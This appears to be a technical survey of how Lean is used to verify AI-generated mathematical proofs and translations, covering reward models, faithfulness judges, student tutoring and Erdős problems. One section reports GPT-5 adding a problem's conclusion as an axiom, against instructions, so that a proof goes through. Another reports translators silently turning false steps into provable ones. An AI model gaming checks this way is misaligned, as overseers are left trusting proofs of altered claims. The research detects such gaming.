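The team also had the trained models choose among several proofs of the same problem. They used the 30 problems in IMO-GradingBench, each of which has about 33 proofs with human grades. For each problem, they drew 16 proofs and had each model accept or reject every one. They then picked one of the accepted proofs at random, or any of the 16 if the model had rejected them all.

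The proof chosen by the LeanPRM-trained model was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. The gain over chance of 3.5 percentage points, or about one more problem out of 30, is too small to make the model a useful filter for olympiad proofs. The PRM800K-trained model did little better than chance because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

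### The missing control

The comparison with PRM800K doesn't isolate the effect of Lean's labels, because the two training sets also differ in the kind of mathematics, the length and style of the solutions, and the models that wrote them. The 500 updates also covered the LeanPRM training set about three times but less than half of PRM800K. To isolate the effect, the team would have to train another model on the same proofs with labels from a language model, which *LeanPRM* acknowledges nobody has done. Yang and colleagues trained Proof-RM on labels from language models, but on different proofs.

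Labels from a strong language model might work as well as Lean's. With only a prompt, Claude Opus 5 reproduced every step label for 80.3% of the proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, and at least one of the remaining disagreements looks like an error in the benchmark. Lean's labels already depend on a language model, because the second model determines which failures count as mathematical.

The benefit may come partly from learning a stricter standard of proof. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) also trained judges of written proofs with reinforcement learning. It hypothesises that the judges improved because they got better at noticing missing justifications and became better calibrated, without reasoning much better about the mathematics. If the same is true of LeanPRM, any labels that penalise missing justifications could produce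 a similar gain. Training a model on Opus 5's labels for the same 10,264 training proofs would show how much Lean adds.

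## When Lean cannot confirm a correct answer

When a system uses Lean to check an answer written in ordinary language, Lean may accept a proof that the answer is right, a proof that it is wrong, or neither. If it accepts neither, the answer may still be right. This ambiguity affected LeanPRM's labels and also affects systems that use Lean to choose answers, grade students or train models.

### Four stages that can fail

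*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking process into four stages, each of which can fail on a correct answer.

1. A program extracts the final answer from each written solution and groups equivalent answers, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4. If it misses an equivalence, one correct answer looks like two rivals. In this study only the four most common answers to each problem went on to the next stage, so a rarer correct answer would never reach Lean.
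2. A language model translates the problem and the answer into a Lean statement. A poor translation can make a true claim false. For example, division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 125/9 equals 13 unless the code says that the numbers are fractions.
3. Lean checks that the statement is well formed. A syntax error, a missing import or a mismatch with the installed library is enough to stop the process here.
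4. A program searches for a proof, and it may not find one even if the statement is true. The program in this study tried a fixed list of Lean's automatic tactics, with 20 seconds for each script.

One test problem is to evaluate cos(2π/15) cos(4π/15) cos(8π/15) cos(16π/15). The answer is 1/16, which follows from the double-angle formula in a few lines, and 27 of the model's 32 solutions reached it. But Lean rejected every translation as badly formed, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the answer.

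Another problem asks for the side length of a triangle inscribed in a parabola. The correct answer, 16√3, appeared in 28 of the 32 solutions, but its translation into Lean failed. One solution gave 16, which the translator turned into the statement 16 = 16, and Lean proved it. A system that always chose the proved answer would have chosen the wrong one.

### How many answers Lean could decide

Bourigault and colleagues used 378 competition problems with short answers. One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote the solutions, and another, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translated them into Lean. The table shows how many of the 1,403 different answers reached each stage.

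| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No usable Lean statement | 741 | 52.8% |
| Statement not well formed | 251 | 17.9% |
| Well-formed statement, no proof | 271 | 19.3% |
| Proof | 140 | 10.0% |

Most of these answers were wrong, because each problem has only one correct answer. The system also never tried to disprove anything, so a wrong answer could at best remain undecided. Lean should still have been able to prove an answer to nearly all the problems, but it did so for only 105 of the 378 (28%). The proved answer with the most votes was correct for about 90 of those 105. The most common answer, chosen without Lean, was correct about 91% of the time.

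Translating with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained to write Lean, raised the share of problems with a proof to 79%. The 32-billion-parameter version of the same model reached only 64%. The two versions produced similar numbers of well-formed statements, but the automatic tactics proved 493 of the smaller model's statements and 347 of the larger model's. Whether Lean confirms a claim therefore depends partly on how the translator phrases it.

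Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better checking, since leaving out part of the problem can make a statement easy to prove. An audit of 45 proofs from the first translator suggested that only about 43% of its proved statements expressed what the problem asked. The Goedel models had no such audit.

### Limiting the risk of trusting a proof

Bourigault and colleagues calculate a margin for each problem to decide when to trust a proof. The margin is the share of solutions that give the most common proved answer, minus the share that give the most common unproved one. In the triangle problem, it is 1/32 − 28/32, or about −0.84. The proved answer was correct for 98% of the 85 problems with a margin of at least 0.5, but only one of the 10 with a negative margin.

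The full rule sets minimums for the margin, the share of solutions whose answers Lean proved, and the share whose answers at least had a well-formed statement. If a problem falls below any of them, the system gives no answer. The aim is an error rate of at most 15% among the accepted answers, with 95% confidence.

Suppose that a rule accepts m answers in a test on problems with known solutions, and k of them are wrong. The upper bound on its true error rate is the value of p that solves

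P(k or fewer errors in m answers, if the error rate is p) = α,

where α is the accepted chance of being misled, here 0.05. In one test, a rule accepted 35 answers and one was wrong. If the researchers had fixed this rule in advance, the bound would be about 12.9%, which meets the target. But they were choosing among 125 combinations of minimum values, and the best-looking one may just have been lucky. The strict method allows for this by dividing α by 125. The bound then rises to 25.7%, and the rule fails.

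The alternative is to choose the rule on one set of problems and test only that rule on another, so that α can stay at 0.05. The table shows how often each method found an acceptable rule in 20 random divisions of the data.

| Translator | Problems with a proof | Strict method | Separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 79% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
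| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 64% | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

With the first translator, the accepted rules produced answers for about 21% of the problems, and 93% of those answers were correct. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, they produced answers for about 48%, and 98% of those were correct.

These results are less impressive next to a rule that used only the model's confidence, which answered 89% of the problems and was right 97% of the time. Lean added little because the problems were easy enough for voting to work well. Lean might have been more useful on a harder set, where voting was right only 40% of the time, but the first translator produced too few proofs for either method to meet a 10% error target. The guarantee applies only to the average error rate on similar problems, so it can't certify any single answer.

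### Correct proofs by students

Those tests covered only final answers. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied full proofs by students in a linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students type or photograph a proof in ordinary language. Their system splits the proof into small steps, translates each into Lean, tries to prove it, and describes the result in English.

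Experts reviewed 137 proofs from 23 study sessions and found 56 fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it wrongly rejected 27% of the correct proofs. The exact rate is uncertain because students often resubmitted a proof after feedback, so some of the 56 are versions of the same work.

The error rate for single steps was much lower. LeanSide rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully (4%). But the proofs averaged about eight steps, and one wrongly rejected step is enough to reject a whole proof.

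LeanSide failed to confirm some correct answers for two main reasons. First, to give quick feedback, it uses fast models supported by a library of small theorems prepared for each problem. A student who took an unusual route might need a theorem that the library lacked. Second, students left out details that a human reader would fill in. For example, a student might write P = UΣV without saying that U, Σ and V are matrices, and the translator could then treat them as ordinary numbers.

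False acceptances were rare. Guo and colleagues found only one wrong step that LeanSide translated faithfully but still accepted. LeanSide had misclassified the step as a restatement of a known fact, and it doesn't check restatements.

However, this count leaves out unfaithful translations, which affected 22 of the 117 wrong steps. Often the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the translator corrected it to produce valid code. Lean then verified the corrected step, and the student saw a green mark. The interface also displays the translated claim in English, and students sometimes found their mistake by noticing that the claim differed from what they had written.

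Students were good at recognising false rejections. They agreed with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate feedback, partly because each message concerned a single step they could check for themselves.

### What to reward when Lean cannot decide

A model in training can't overrule its judge in this way, so the training method has to specify what reward an undecided result gets. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in *JURY-RL*, a method for training on problems without known answers. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A pipeline then translates the candidate into Lean up to eight times, uses a language model to select a faithful translation, and tries up to 16 times to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, the attempts that gave the candidate answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

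If there is no proof, the simplest choice is to give every attempt zero, but then the model learns nothing from the problem. Rewarding the most common answer anyway would reinforce popular mistakes. Chen and colleagues instead use a reward called ResZero, which slightly penalises the unproved majority and redistributes reward among the other answers. Let α be the share of attempts that gave the majority answer, and let c be a small constant, set to 0.01. The rewards are

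- −cα + cα² for an attempt with the majority answer
- α(z − ū) + cα² for any other attempt.

Here z is the share of the other minority attempts that gave the same answer as this one, and ū is the average of z over the minority. The rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose four attempts answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and Lean can't prove A. For each B attempt, z is 2/3, because two of the other three minority attempts also answer B. For the C attempt, z is 0, so the average over the four minority attempts is 0.5. The last column divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, as the training algorithm does.

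| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unproved majority | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| B | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| C | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

The main effect is to favour the second most common answer over rarer ones. Nothing in the formula depends on whether B is correct.

The method can do more harm when the majority answer is correct but Lean fails to prove it. If seven attempts give the correct answer and one gives a wrong one, the wrong attempt receives a reward of +0.0077 and each correct one receives −0.0011. These rewards are tiny, but dividing them by their standard deviation produces advantages of about +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if the wrong attempt had been the only correct one.

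The published figures allow an estimate of how often a majority answer without a proof is correct. The Lean pipeline accepted 88.0% of correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, with the wrong acceptances coming mainly from bad translations. In one training run, the share of problems without a proof fell from 47% to 29%. If both rates stayed the same throughout, the majority answer was correct for about 13% of these problems at the start and 28% at the end. So as the model improves, ResZero penalises correct answers in a growing share of the cases where it applies.

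In practice, the method still worked well. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general abilities.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Learned judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote, no Lean | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean, with majority vote if undecided | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
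| Lean, with zero if undecided | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, with ResZero if undecided | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

ResZero did about as well as training on known answers and beat the zero reward by 0.7 to 1.9 points. When the majority answer was wrong, 78% to 85% of the groups contained no correct attempt, so ResZero could seldom steer the model towards a correct answer. It probably helps by keeping the model's answers varied.

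False rejections also seem to have had little effect on final accuracy. With one proof attempt instead of 16, the pipeline confirmed only about 30% of correct answers, yet accuracy on validation problems ended at a similar level. Falling back on the majority vote was the worst choice for all three models, and for two of them it was far worse than not using Lean.

### Making Lean test the right step

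Lean's results can also be combined with other evidence. Bourigault and colleagues describe Safe, a 2025 system that uses Lean to check individual steps after a model has written its solution. Safe merges the results with scores from a process reward model, so a step that Lean can't confirm still gets a score.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about which Lean results count. It looks for the first error in a written proof, and it uses a Lean result only if the formal statement matches the step being checked. Suppose a proof starts from x = 3, wrongly concludes that x² = 6, and then concludes that x² > 5. Lean can prove that x = 3 implies x² > 5, but that proof never uses the false claim that x² = 6. To catch the error, the system has to use Lean to check whether x = 3 implies x² = 6.

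FaithSieve works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into small inferences, recording what the proof has established before and after each one.
2. It flags suspicious inferences and turns them, along with some of the steps before them, into precise claims.
3. Another prompt compares each claim with its Lean translation and scores how well they match. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation or gives up.
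4. If the claim looks true, the system tries to prove it in Lean. If it looks false, the system tries to prove its negation or find a counterexample.
5. A language model combines the results with its own review and names the first wrong step, if there is one.

The matching score is

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol,

where the three parts, each between 0 and 1, rate the assumptions, the conclusion and the overall meaning. If the translation keeps all the assumptions (1.0) but changes the conclusion badly (0.25), and its overall score is 0.8, then S is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

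The system can show that a step is wrong by proving its negation. If it proves neither the step nor its negation within ten minutes, it records the result as inconclusive and doesn't count this against the step.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs in which experts had marked the first error or found none. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right result using different parts of the system.

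| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the proof directly | 72.3% |
| Small inferences, reviewed without formal checks | 73.4% |
| Full system without the matching requirement | 70.9% |
| Full system without small inferences | 60.9% |
| Full system | 81.4% |

The formal evidence made the results slightly worse without the matching requirement, but with the requirement the score rose by eight points. On 200 university-level proofs, the full system was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for direct reading. However, the matching check still accepted 13 of 20 unfaithful statements in a human audit.

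### Deciding whether the mathematics or the code failed

The systems so far leave an undecided case as it is or fall back on other evidence. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use the failure to decide what to try next. In *MAGENTA*, one model solves the problem, a second translates the problem and answer into Lean, and a third writes the proof. A language-model judge first checks that the translation is faithful. If the proof then fails, the same model, with a different prompt, reads the solution, the code and Lean's error messages and decides where the fault lies:

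- If the fault is in the code, the prover tries again with the same answer and statement.
- If it is in the mathematics, the first model gets the error messages and solves the problem again.

The first solution to one competition problem contained π⁷ instead of the correct π⁶. No change to the Lean code could have proved that answer, so the judge sent the problem back for a new solution.

Leang and colleagues tested MAGENTA on 93 competition problems with known answers. It scored 100% with each of four models as the solver. The weakest of the four, K2-Horizon-7B, scored 74.2% on its own. The comparison favours MAGENTA, because it could make many attempts and the models working alone had only one. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.9% in one attempt, so the problems also left strong models little room to improve.

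With K2-Horizon-7B, MAGENTA produced Lean proofs for all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, after an average of 5.7 new solutions per problem. When the system generated 8 to 16 independent proofs and ignored Lean's error messages, it solved only one. Using the messages clearly helped, but this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from correctly distinguishing the two kinds of fault.

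Such decisions are difficult. LeanPRM relied on a language model to make the same distinction, and the audit disputed many of the model's decisions. A mistake does less harm in MAGENTA than in LeanPRM, where the wrong label stays in the training data. In MAGENTA, it leads to an unnecessary new solution or more wasted work on the code, and the final answer still needs a Lean proof.

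## Judging whether a Lean statement says what the original said

MAGENTA and FaithSieve both use a language model to check whether a Lean statement matches the original before they rely on a proof of it. Lean can't make this check itself, so a person or a learned judge has to compare the two statements, and may judge them wrongly.

### A test with two questions

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, base the comparison on two questions:

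1. If the Lean statement is true, does the original follow?
2. If the original is true, does the Lean statement follow?

A translation is "faithful" if the Lean statement and the original imply each other. It is "stronger" if the Lean statement implies the original but not the reverse, which is acceptable because a proof of the Lean statement also proves the original. It is "different" if the Lean statement doesn't imply the original.

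One theorem in their textbook on numerical methods for differential equations applies to a certain type of n × n matrix for every n. An AI agent wrote seven Lean theorems for it, covering n = 1 to n = 7. The textbook theorem implies all seven, but they don't cover 8 × 8 matrices, so the translation is "different". Lean accepted all seven proofs, so anyone who only counted accepted theorems would have recorded seven successes.

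Meek and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro apply the test to three textbooks that AI agents had translated into Lean. The first row is their own project.

| Subject of the textbook | Statements judged | Faithful | Stronger | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 95 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Analysis | 1,864 | 73% | 2% | 25% |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 82% | 1% | 18% |

Mathlib contains little numerical analysis, which may explain the high rate in the first row. The second row is weaker evidence than the others because, for all but 30 statements, the judge received the translating system's description of the theorem instead of the textbook's wording.

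Two of the researchers regraded 20 statements from the numerical analysis project. They agreed with all ten of the judge's "acceptable" verdicts and eight of its ten "different" verdicts. If a fifth of all the judge's "different" verdicts were wrong, the true rate is about 34%, but ten statements are too few for a precise correction.

One of the two disputed verdicts concerned the definition of a power-bounded matrix. The textbook calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant limits the size of all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant M as an input, so it means "power-bounded by M", and adding "for some M" gives the textbook's meaning. Mathlib often uses this style, but the judge mistook the input for an extra assumption.

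### Translators that correct mistakes

LeanSide's translator sometimes corrected a student's slip instead of translating it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. Eight translators turned the false steps into Lean, and a prover tried to prove the resulting statements. If it proved one, the translator had almost certainly changed the step's meaning.

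One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5. The researchers made the step false by changing the number 45 in it to 51. The translator Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but it made x a natural number in the false version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

All four translators specially trained to write Lean silently corrected many false steps, a serious fault in a system meant to find errors. Of the four, Goedel handled correct steps best but also corrected false ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training on provable statements teaches a translator to produce something provable, even when the original is false.

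### Whether models alter a problem to prove it

A model that writes both the translation and the proof can cheat by changing the problem until a proof goes through. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. It writes the premises as Lean axioms and tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. The problems involve everyday things like cats and medals, so no library restricts how the model defines them.

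In the one-stage set-up, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. There were three versions:

- The model chose its own answer.
- The instructions named an answer to prove, and each problem ran once with "true" and once with "false".
- The instructions also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

In the two-stage set-up, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received a second request to supply the proof without changing anything else.

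Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating in the one-stage set-up. When told to prove the wrong answer, the models usually reported failure. In 124 cases, a proof compiled but gave the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, rated the translation faithful in 95 of them. A faithful translation can lead to a "wrong" answer if the problem is faulty, and some of the problems had contradictory premises. The hint did seem to have an effect, as the judge rated the translation unfaithful in 17 of the 49 wrong answers with the hint, compared with 12 of the 75 without it.

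In the two-stage set-up, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts (12%), against its instructions. Kim and colleagues examined 105 of these cases and found that in 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It tended to do this after its first attempts at a proof failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, and its errors came from the translation stage instead.

In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't connect it to the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics. The premise and the conclusion became the same formula, which made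 the proof trivial, a consequence mentioned in its written reasoning.

A program can catch GPT-5's method by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage, much as comparator does. This comparison can't catch DeepSeek-R1's method, because nothing changed between the stages. The learned judge missed that method too, along with a one-stage translation that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed and some false alarms.

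The finding that cheating was rare therefore applies only to cheating that these checks could detect. The checks would usually have missed an unfaithful translation that led to the right answer, and the researchers examined only a sample of the right answers. The two-stage results may also exaggerate the problem, because a model that noticed a bad translation in the second stage was not allowed to go back and fix it.

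### How often a judge agrees with human reviewers

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 227 statements from university textbooks in algebra, analysis and topology, and accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

On a random sample of 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. Its acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances, but only four of the seven rejections of code that compiled. Two reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of the translations, depending on the pair.

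The rule rejected many translations by an agent that Zhang and colleagues built from GPT-5.2. The agent's code compiled for 87% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 58%. Human reviewers read all 67 rejected translations that had compiled and confirmed errors in 81%.

One of these errors shows how hard the comparison can be. The textbook says that a nonempty set of n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation but is false, because Mathlib defines an "inverse" for every matrix and uses the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave the Lean version 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

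Lean's error messages helped the agent write many more faithful translations, but also helped it turn broken code into valid code with the wrong meaning. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 24% of the statements, and the judges accepted 20%. When it could read the error messages and try again, 89% compiled but the judges accepted only 56%.

### Using Lean to check the judge

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 83% of each model's translations and rejected 54 that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed these rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the review. The review found translation errors in only four cases. It attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to faulty textbook statements, and seven to a combination of the two.

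A review by language models is not conclusive, especially when one of the models is reviewing its own translations. On earlier cases that humans had labeled, the same procedure missed about one error in six. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that Lean could check. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs, and a fixed program confirmed that the proofs established the right claims and used only the standard axioms.

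| Claim tested in Lean | Cases tried | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected translation is equivalent to one by the other model that the judge accepted | 10 | 9 |
| The judge's stated reason is false | 9 | 4 |
| The rejected translation is equivalent to one that human reviewers accepted | 9 | 4 |

Some rejections appear in more than one row, so Lean provided evidence about 15 of the 54. In one case, the textbook says that the permutations (1 2) and (1 2 3) generate all the permutations of three objects. GPT-6 Astra wrote the second permutation as a product of two swaps. GPT-5.2 objected that in Mathlib this product is the inverse of the intended one. But Mathlib applies the right-hand swap first, which gives the intended permutation, and Lean confirmed this by direct calculation.

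Five of the nine stated reasons remained undecided. Three were about whether a Lean definition matched the textbook's, which Lean cannot check. The other two needed a theorem about integration that Mathlib lacks.

The three kinds of evidence differ in strength. Refuting a stated reason shows that the judge reasoned badly, but the translation could still be wrong in some other way. The nine equivalent pairs show that the judge was inconsistent, but not which grade in each pair was right. In one pair, the judge gave identical translations grades of 10 and 2. Equivalence to a translation that people accepted is the best evidence of a mistaken rejection, but it isn't conclusive, because elsewhere in the study the human majority accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be unfaithful.

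Most of GPT-5.2's rejections could be mistaken even if it hasn't become a worse judge. Suppose it rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. The table shows the expected result for 1,000 translations.

| Unfaithful translations | Correctly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

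This is the reverse of the earlier calculation, in which correct answers were rare and most acceptances were mistaken. As translators improve, a rejection by the same judge becomes weaker evidence of an error. If the judge were used as a training reward, a growing share of the penalties would fall on good translations.

### Why equivalence does not settle faithfulness

Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other. Equivalent statements can have different meanings, since any two proved theorems are equivalent. Once Lean has a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, it can prove that Fermat's Last Theorem implies 2 + 2 = 4 by ignoring the assumption. With a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it can prove the reverse implication in the same way.

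Cornish and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary translator that turns every true statement into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1, which preserves truth value but discards the content. Meek and colleagues therefore told their judge to look for similar meaning as well as implication in both directions. Zhang and colleagues required each direction of an equivalence proof to use its assumption. They report that the nine proofs for pairs of model translations worked by expanding definitions or matching the parts of the two statements directly. This makes a trivial equivalence unlikely, but the proofs still compare one piece of Lean code with another, so someone first has to judge that one of them matches the textbook.

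Lean is better at exposing certain unfaithful statements than at confirming faithful ones. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that many problems have only one right answer in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. If Lean proves two answers to such a problem, the statement must be wrong. In their example, children share 12 candies and get 4 each, and the question is how many children there are. The translation left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean could prove both 3 and 6.

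This check flagged at least 6.1% of the statements from three open translation models and 1.8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. These are minimum error rates, because the check misses any unfaithful statement for which the prover doesn't find a second answer.

### Whether to judge statements instead of proofs

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that researchers focus on the wrong kind of judging. Once a theorem is in Lean, the kernel can check any proof of it, so experts and language models only need to judge whether the Lean theorem is the one people meant. Miranda mainly criticizes QEDBench, a benchmark of written university-level proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues, who built it, decided against Lean because of the work needed to prepare formal versions, and Miranda thinks this led them to measure something that Lean makes unnecessary.

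The argument is strong where the library already has the right definitions. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people have less to read. The kernel is also much more reliable than the QEDBench judges. But a valid proof may be of the wrong statement, which Miranda considers worse than no proof. This happened when an AI system proved an easier version of Erdős problem 124.

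The main reply is that much of mathematics isn't in Lean yet. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, found that translating a research theorem directly often fails because Mathlib lacks the concepts it uses. Their system, Theo, first writes the missing definitions. To test each one, it lists well-known facts that should hold if the definition is right and tries to prove them in Lean. A failure suggests that the definition is wrong or awkward to use. Theo also enters results from earlier papers as axioms, which a reader has to compare with those papers. People therefore have more to check than a one-line theorem.

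But Theo's results also show that the gap is narrowing. It produced Lean proofs of the main theorems of seven research papers, two of them with no extra axioms, and found a gap in one published proof. Human experts checked that the Lean versions were faithful. On a sample of competition problems already stated in Lean, the cost averaged about $5 per problem. Meek and colleagues had more trouble with their textbook. Of its 175 statements, 84 got a complete Lean proof, 12 had a Lean statement but an unfinished proof, and 79 had no Lean statement. This fits Miranda's view that writing the statement is often the harder part, although the agent may not have reached some of those 79.

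A more basic objection is that a Lean proof of a QEDBench theorem would not show whether a model's written argument for it is sound. The benchmark's problems come from textbooks and exams, so the theorems are already known to be true. To check the argument with Lean, someone would have to translate it step by step, as LeanSide does for students, and then judge whether each translated step is faithful. Teachers and referees assessing a written argument would still need a judge that reads proofs.

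Miranda's proposal is most useful when people only need to know whether a theorem is true. Even then, the judge's remaining task is difficult. In the studies above, learned judges missed a changed premise, misread Mathlib's conventions and gave different grades to identical code. People should therefore still read the statement and any new definitions before they rely on an important result.

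## Erdős problems: valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even an exact Lean translation can state the wrong problem, because the original wording may not match what its author meant. Some of the best-documented cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left more than a thousand of them in his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects the problems on the Erdős Problems website.

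AI developers have worked on the Erdős problems in two ways. Some systems write formal proofs in Lean, which checks them. Others write proofs in ordinary language, and a learned judge selects the ones worth showing to experts.

### The easier version of problem 124

Nguyễn (2025) reported on 30 November, in the Lean community forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Harmonic's Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had run the system on the problem.

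The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the lists of powers are:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. For example, 12 = 1 + 4 + 7. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must also add up to at least 1. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

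This version has a short proof. Brown's criterion says that, with the entries in increasing order, the sums cover every whole number if each entry x is at most 1 more than the total of the entries before it. For a base d, the entries before x are 1, d, d² and so on, with total (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the next power in that list. Since dᵐ is at least x, this total is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1, and the criterion always holds.

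The question in the original 1996 paper, by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, is harder. It allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, where k is any whole number of at least 1, so the 1s are excluded. The bases must then have no common factor, because if they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even. Without the 1s, the total for each base is lower and the short argument fails.

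Mathematicians noticed the difference within hours. Forty-one minutes after the first message in the thread, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was right. He also noted that the proof was very short, which is unusual for an interesting open problem. About two and a half hours later, Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions and that Aristotle had proved the easier one. Erdős had asked only the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the harder question there, but called this pure speculation.

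Accounts differ on what went wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) calls the case a misformalization that nobody detected until the AI found a trivial proof. But Bloom confirmed that the proof answers a question Erdős asked in at least one source. The Lean statement contained a separate mistake, an unintended extra assumption, but according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the Google DeepMind library that supplied the statement, Aristotle's proof didn't need it. The more serious fault was in the 1997 wording, so comparing the Lean code with that wording would not have revealed it.

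### Problem 728 and its missing upper limit

Problem 728 is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than εn, and a + b must exceed n by more than C log n, where ε is a small positive number and C is a positive constant.

The published statement is trivial. If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, so one divides the other. The sum a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n for large n.

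*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading of the problem on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument, and Aristotle had translated it into Lean. Users of the website's forum found the problem's wording too vague to tell whether this was the intended reading. They agreed to call the proof a partial result, then settled on what the problem should say. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof of it.

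The repaired version adds an upper limit, so the excess a + b − n must now lie between C log n and C′ log n, where 0 < C < C′. This rules out a = b = n, because the excess is then n, which is far too large. The triple a = 7, b = 5, n = 10 still works when C = 0.5 and C′ = 1, because 10! × 2! is exactly 12 times 7! × 5!, and the excess of 2 lies between 0.5 log 10 (about 1.15) and log 10 (about 2.30). The new proof shows that there are infinitely many such triples for any choice of the two constants.

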